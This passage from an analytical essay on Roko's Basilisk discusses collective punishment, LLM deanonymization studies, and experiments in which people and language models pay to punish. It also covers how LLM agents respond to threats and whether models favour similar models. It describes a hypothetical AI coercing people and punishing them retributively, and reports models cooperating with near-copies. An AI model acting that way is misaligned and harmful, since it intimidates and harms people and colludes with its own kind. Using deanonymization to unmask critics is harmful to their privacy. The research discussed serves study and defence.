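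An AI already in power might use this kind of intimidation against people who could report its misconduct. Roko's AI would have to apply it to the past, where it could observe only how long people took to build it. A delay is much weaker evidence of one person's conduct than an audit is in a firm with only one possible informant.

### Punishing the whole group

A punisher that cannot find the culprit may punish everybody who might be guilty. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, argue that this is more common than legal theorists admit. During protests at the presidential inauguration in January 2017, police in the United States arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and legal observers, for damage that a handful had done. Prosecutors had dropped all remaining charges by 2018, but the cases had already cost the defendants a great deal of money and caused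 them great distress.

*Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) compares punishing one suspect with punishing everyone when an offender is hiding in a group of innocent people. In a group of five, a fine of 20 on each person deters the offender as well as a fine of 100 on one person picked at random, since the offender expects to lose 20 either way. If the authorities can investigate, looking for the individual offender always deters at least as well as punishing everyone.

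The answer is different if the authorities want retribution. Suppose they value punishing the real offender at 10 and count each innocent person punished as a loss of 1. Punishing all five suspects is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, while punishing one at random is worth a fifth of that. With more than 11 suspects, neither is worth doing. An AI that wanted retribution and could not identify the non-helpers might also punish everyone in a small group of suspects. But this would give no one in the group a reason to help, because helpers would be punished too.

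Group punishment deters in this model because only one person is tempted to offend. If that person behaves, there is no offence and nobody pays a fine. The Basilisk's targets are all tempted to refuse, so each one's safety depends on the others. If the AI will punish all 100 members of a group unless every one of them helps, a member who refuses is certain to be punished, and one who helps escapes only if the other 99 also help. If each of the others is 99% likely to help, helping gives a 37% chance of escape. If each is 90% likely to help, the chance falls to about 1 in 34,000. For a group the size of humanity, it is practically zero, so helping offers almost no protection.

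Dillbary and Miceli survey earlier writers on collective liability, who stress that it makes people watch one another. If a whole village will be punished for one man's crime, the other villagers have a reason to stop him or hand him over. This could work for the Basilisk in a small group whose members could see who was shirking, provided they expected the AI to spare a group that helped. It would work badly among strangers who could pretend to help.

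An AI could also set a condition it could easily check, such as the date of its own creation. It might punish everyone if it arrived after 2050 and no one if it arrived earlier. It would not need to identify anyone, but each person would have very little influence on the outcome. Helping would also make the AI more likely to exist, which is itself a danger. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 50% chance of arriving after 2050. Helping then makes a person safer only if it lowers the chance of a late arrival by more than it raises the chance of existence.

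### How well records identify people

Some opponents would hide behind pseudonyms, which now give much less protection than they did in 2010. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models could match pseudonymous writing to a person. One test used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, the system correctly identified 226 of the members (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times.

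In a harder test, the system started from a known professional profile and searched about 89,000 accounts for the one belonging to the same person. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, it found 45% of the accounts it was looking for, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

The system did much worse when people had written less about themselves. Given only comments about films from different Reddit communities, it linked 2.8% of users at the same standard of accuracy. At a looser standard of 90%, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

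Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on anonymised interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published. Out of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the system correctly identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers judged the matches by hand and could not be certain. Li had earlier identified six out of 24. According to Lermen and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2025) reported 85–92% accuracy in inferring personal details from pseudonymous accounts, but searched manually to connect those details to a real person.

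These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful opponent, because people who link a forum account to a professional profile aren't trying to hide and may have revealed more about themselves. Matching also gets harder as the population grows. In the professional-profile test, with 90% accuracy required, the match rate fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. The researchers' rough projections are about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. They also mention a study of anonymised court decisions in which even the best models struggled to identify the people involved.

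Still, a future AI could apply much better methods to any old records that survived. Even a 45% chance of identifying an opponent, with few innocent people accused, would give a gap of about 0.45. Using the figures in the first table, helping would then be the better choice if f exceeded about 1 in 220. A pseudonym might therefore not protect someone who had argued against the AI.

### What no record contains

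All these tests concern people who wrote something, so they show nothing about someone who read Roko's post, thought it over and closed the page. A server might have recorded the visit, but it could not have recorded whether the visitor understood the argument or why they did nothing about it. If visitors wrote nothing down, their records would be the same whether they refused on principle, were short of money or forgot about it by the next morning.

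A superintelligence might question people who were still alive, or even examine their brains. This could reveal a lot about what they want now, but it would be a less reliable guide to what they thought decades earlier, because people forget their reasons and invent better ones. The superintelligence would not have this evidence about people who had died.

The AI could try to avoid the problem by punishing everyone who could not prove that they had helped, so that it would never need to look for secret opponents. Since real help usually leaves records, d would be close to 1 and e fairly low. This is a serious answer to the objection about evidence, but the AI would also punish people who had never heard of the argument, because they would have no proof either. Suppose that section three's loss of 1 came from punishing 10,000 people. The policy there stopped being worthwhile when the loss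 reached about 9,900, which at the same rate would mean punishing 99 million people. Punishing eight billion would far exceed that limit.

The AI could feasibly apply such a rule to a smaller population, such as everyone who had belonged to a forum where the argument was famous. Those people would be in more danger than the general public, and staying silent would not protect them. The rule would still reward anyone who faked a record of helping.

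Perfect evidence would raise d to 1 and lower e to 0, but it would not give the AI a reason to punish. Baliga and colleagues assume that their defender always gains something by retaliating against the guilty party, perhaps because retaliation stops an attack in progress, discourages later ones or satisfies a desire for revenge. An AI that loses 1 by punishing a refuser and gains nothing in return will not punish that person, even when it is certain of their guilt.

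## Whether real people and AI systems behave as the arguments assume

An AI that gains nothing by punishing a refuser has no reason to do it, but people in that position often punish anyway. In several experiments, players have given up money they could not get back to hurt someone who behaved badly. If an AI behaved like these players, f in the target's inequality could be well above zero without any unusual decision theory. The earlier arguments also assume that targets work out whether a threat is credible before responding, which is doubtful for both people and language models.

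### People who pay to punish

In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a standard version in which four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44. People typically put in about half their tokens at first and fewer in later rounds.

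In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment that added punishment to a public goods game. Players could pay to reduce someone else's earnings but got no material benefit from it. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free-riders drove the punishment.

A player might still punish in the hope of making a free-rider behave better. Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak (2010) tested this by hiding punishments until the end of the experiment, when nobody could change how they had played. People still punish substantially under such conditions. But Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, doubted that this ruled out deterrence as a motive, because someone who learns of a punishment afterwards might behave better outside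 the laboratory.

They therefore designed a game in which the offender might never find out. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee returned nothing, a quarter or half of it to one of the two. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff by 2 francs per franc spent. In the "open" condition, the trustee later received a message about the punishment. In the "hidden" condition, the trustee received no message and knew too little about the sums involved to work out from the final payment whether they had been punished.

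The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23, and each played 54 one-off games. Even when the trustee would not find out, they punished trustees who had kept everything more than trustees who had returned a fair share. If fairness had not affected whether victims punished in secret, a pattern this strong would have appeared less than 1% of the time. The men also punished less when a computer had chosen the same unfair amount, so a dislike of unequal payoffs cannot fully explain the result. But they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, and they punished less on the bystander's behalf than on their own.

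Afterwards the men rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 on a five-point scale and retribution at 1.75. Their ratings for retribution did not correlate with how much they had punished in secret, so they may not have known why they punished.

Researchers dispute how strong this purely retributive motive is. A later preregistered experiment with 1,959 participants found very little evidence that people want offenders merely to suffer. Participants wanted offenders to know what they had done wrong, and some accepted a milder punishment in return for the chance to explain it. An AI that wanted the same would gain nothing by harming a dead person's reputation, since that person could never learn the reason.

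### Why an AI might not share the motive

Krasnow (2016) explains punishment on behalf of others as the product of a psychology that evolved to deter people from mistreating the punisher. This psychology only has to benefit the punisher on average in the conditions where it evolved, so it can produce behaviour that looks irrational in an unusual setting, such as an anonymous laboratory game. If this is right, human retribution resembles the advantageous dispositions that Gauthier and Parfit argued about, except that people evolved it rather than deciding to acquire it.

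An AI has no such ancestry. It might acquire a similar disposition if its developers trained it to deal repeatedly with other agents, where a reputation for retaliating is useful, or if it learned to imitate people. Either would give it the kind of retributive goal discussed in section two, but an AI that wishes to exist need not have developed in either way.

The experiments also suggest that retribution depends on a perceived wrong. Crockett's punishers were reacting to someone who had accepted their money and deliberately given nothing back. A person who declined to donate in 2010 had accepted nothing from the AI and broken no agreement with it. An AI with human feelings about fairness might not consider this a wrong, particularly if the person had never thought they owed it anything.

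### Language models that pay to punish

Language models learn from human writing, so they are the AI systems most likely to have picked up human habits of punishment. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models from four companies. They tested one model from each company that answers directly and one that reasons at length first (for Anthropic, both were Claude 3.7 Sonnet in different settings).

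In one game, the model was told that it had given 50 points to a partner who had given nothing back. It could give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner, or do nothing. In another, the model was told that one participant had taken points from a second, and it could give up 6 points to punish the taker. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with each model. The table shows how often models from three of the companies chose to punish.

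| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

A player who cared only about points, and expected no further rounds, would never give up the 6 points to punish. By that standard, most of these models punished far too much. GPT-4o also reversed the human pattern by rarely punishing a partner who had wronged it but nearly always punishing on behalf of a stranger.

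In all four families, the reasoning models punished their own partners less than their non-reasoning counterparts did. But the reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more on another's behalf. These results give only partial support to the hope, based on the argument from waste, that more careful reasoning would eliminate the punishment. Reasoning reduced generosity much more consistently than it reduced punishment. GPT-4o contributed to a public good in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first.

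These results do not isolate retribution, because the prompts described future interaction as "uncertain", so a model could have given up the 6 points to get better treatment later. Ruling this out would require something like Crockett's hidden condition, in which the model knows that its partner will never learn of the punishment and that the two will never meet again.

### Working back from the last move

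The argument from waste also assumes that the AI, and the person trying to predict it, can apply backward induction. Teo tested whether language models do this by having Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, play ten rounds of the public goods game. Human contributions fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size.

The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as the theory of repeated games would suggest. But they kept contributing in the final round, even when Teo's prompt made clear that it was the last. Teo infers that they recognised a general type of game and retrieved a suitable style of play, without working through the game in front of them. Teo's study is a working draft about one family of fairly small models. It also cites contrary evidence from a 2026 benchmark by Affonso,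 covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models switched to defecting in the last round.

People do not reason very far ahead either. In a game called the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, someone who expects everyone else to work that out should pick 22, and so on down to 0. First guesses cluster around 37, which suggests that most people take only one or two steps of this reasoning. Teo mentions one comparison in which frontier models guessed about 18.

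Selten's chain-store argument takes 20 such steps, so people understandably find it unconvincing. The objection that punishment is wasteful takes only two, one for the AI's last decision and one for the person who foresees it, and a typical reader can follow both. The case for a punishing AI is harder to follow because the reader has to consider how the AI's policy depends on their own prediction of it.

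### How language models respond to threats

Unlike studies of punishment, which put the model in the AI's position, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) puts it in the position of a threat's target. To make threats against AI agents less destructive, the researchers gave the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything its owner values.

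Suppose a rival tells a restaurant owner's AI agent that it will spend $100 spreading damaging rumours unless the owner pays for a listing in its directory. The owner could have trained the agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing the rumours. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the restaurant is not harmed. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this training does not make the rival worse off, but it works only if the rival believes that the agent really cares about the burnt money.

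Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive surrogate threat and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by the time the paper appeared, and sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario.

The preliminary tests are the most relevant to the Basilisk. Some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless ones, and strong models often did so as readily as they gave in to threats of real harm. The researchers suggest that this happens because pointless threats are rare in training text, where someone who threatens to bake very salty bread probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. Neither kind of model based its response on what the threatener would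 do and how much it would hurt.

Such behaviour would have made the surrogate goals impossible to test, so the researchers rewrote their prompts to get more varied answers and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The main results therefore show whether a model treats two kinds of threat alike, but not how often it would give in without the rewritten prompts.

Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) made responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. A three-step procedure did nearly as well. The model decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context, so the harmlessness of the original threat could not affect its response. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where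 money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models.

A person frightened of the Basilisk could not easily use the same defence. They would have to dread some harmless event as much as torture, and the AI would have to know this and threaten the harmless event instead. Nobody can retrain their own fears so precisely. The method is more practical for an AI agent that faces threats from other AIs.

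### Newcomb-like questions

The Basilisk argument depends more on whether an AI would follow a logical decision theory than on how it plays ordinary games. Researchers assembled a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this kind. Some test attitudes, such as whether an exact copy should cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Others test understanding and have a correct answer.

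One question of the second kind is whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The mask would help her if she followed evidential decision theory. Without it, she would take both boxes even if she saw the million dollars, because leaving the $1,000 behind would tell her nothing new. The predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. With the mask on, she would take only the large box because doing so would be good evidence that it held the money, so the predictor would fill it.

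The paper measures how similar two models are by counting how often they choose the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. The paper reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate, as a logical decision theory would recommend to an agent facing its near-copy. But a model might also cooperate with similar models because it favours its own kind, or because it was trained on text that praises cooperation between twins. None of these explanations implies that a model would punish people who are nothing like it.

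### What answers to prompts can show

Suppose someone took o1's punishment rate of 4 in 100 as an estimate of f. In section one's example, helping was the better choice once f exceeded 1 in 300, so this person would decide to help. Even a model that never punished in 100 trials would not reassure them, because a model that punished 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing the same result. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 300 with the same confidence would take about 900 trials with no punishments, or about 900,000 if the threatened punishment were a thousand times worse.

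But o1's 4% measures how often one model, in reply to one prompt, fined an imaginary partner 30 points, which is not an estimate of f. The points are worth nothing to the model, so giving up 6 of them is no real sacrifice. The answers also depend heavily on wording, as Oesterheld and colleagues found when they had to rewrite their prompts. Li and Shirado did not tell the models in their repeated game that it would continue, partly because a model might have learned from published research how people are supposed to play. Training data probably also include much discussion of the Basilisk, so a model asked about punishing non-helpers might repeat that discussion.

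Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, but testing them would not solve the main problem, which is that no prompt puts a language model in a superintelligence's position. A superintelligence could inspect and change its own motives, and would know that nobody could stop it. If Crockett's volunteers could not accurately explain why they had punished someone a few minutes earlier, a model's prediction of what a different and far more capable system would do deserves even less weight than their explanations.

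The tests are modestly useful because they show that an AI can accept a loss to punish without having worked out that it will benefit, so nobody can assume that every AI will behave like the rational agent in section two. This tendency also varies widely between the models tested, which suggests that training affects it and that developers could look for it and try to reduce it.

### Whom the argument has frightened

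The evidence about how the Basilisk affects the people it targets is mostly anecdotal. Roko wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had worried about the punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. This person wanted to stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the story. If it is true, the argument frightened someone who was already working on the problem, and the nightmares may not have led them to help more.

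Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and LessWrong user, said that only a few people on the forum seemed to take the argument very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people were so confident about who was affected. He knew the community well, but people may have kept their fears to themselves, especially while the ban was in force and others were mocking the subject.

In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the Basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she persisted in trying to save the world. This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who do too little to save the world. For someone with LaSota's belief, helping raises the chance of punishment, so the bracket in the target's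 inequality is negative. Her case suggests that the idea can preoccupy a person without motivating them to help create Roko's AI.

Nobody has counted the people whom the argument has frightened, or those who changed their plans because of it. The closest evidence is a voluntary 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers. Of the roughly 1,600 who answered a question on anxiety, 142 said the Basilisk had made them anxious, and another 189 said it had but that they worried about everything. On a separate question, 93 people said they had at some point worried about it for a day or longer. Seventy-five people, about 5% of those who gave an opinion, thought Roko's argument was correct, though eight of them said they did not know what it was.

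People who had worried about the Basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to Yudkowsky's institute. The more likely explanation is that people who worry about AI in general are more inclined both to donate and to worry about the Basilisk, though the threat may have worked on some of them. Those who thought the argument correct gave about 5% of all the money donated, which is no more than their share of the respondents. Volunteers reported their own donations, and a few false answers could change these figures considerably.

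Even if the argument had frightened many people into helping, that would not give a future AI a reason to carry out the punishment. Those people would have been reacting to a forum post and its retellings, which do not depend on what the AI would do. As section three showed, when people's behavior does not depend on what the AI would do, a policy of punishing only wastes the AI's resources.
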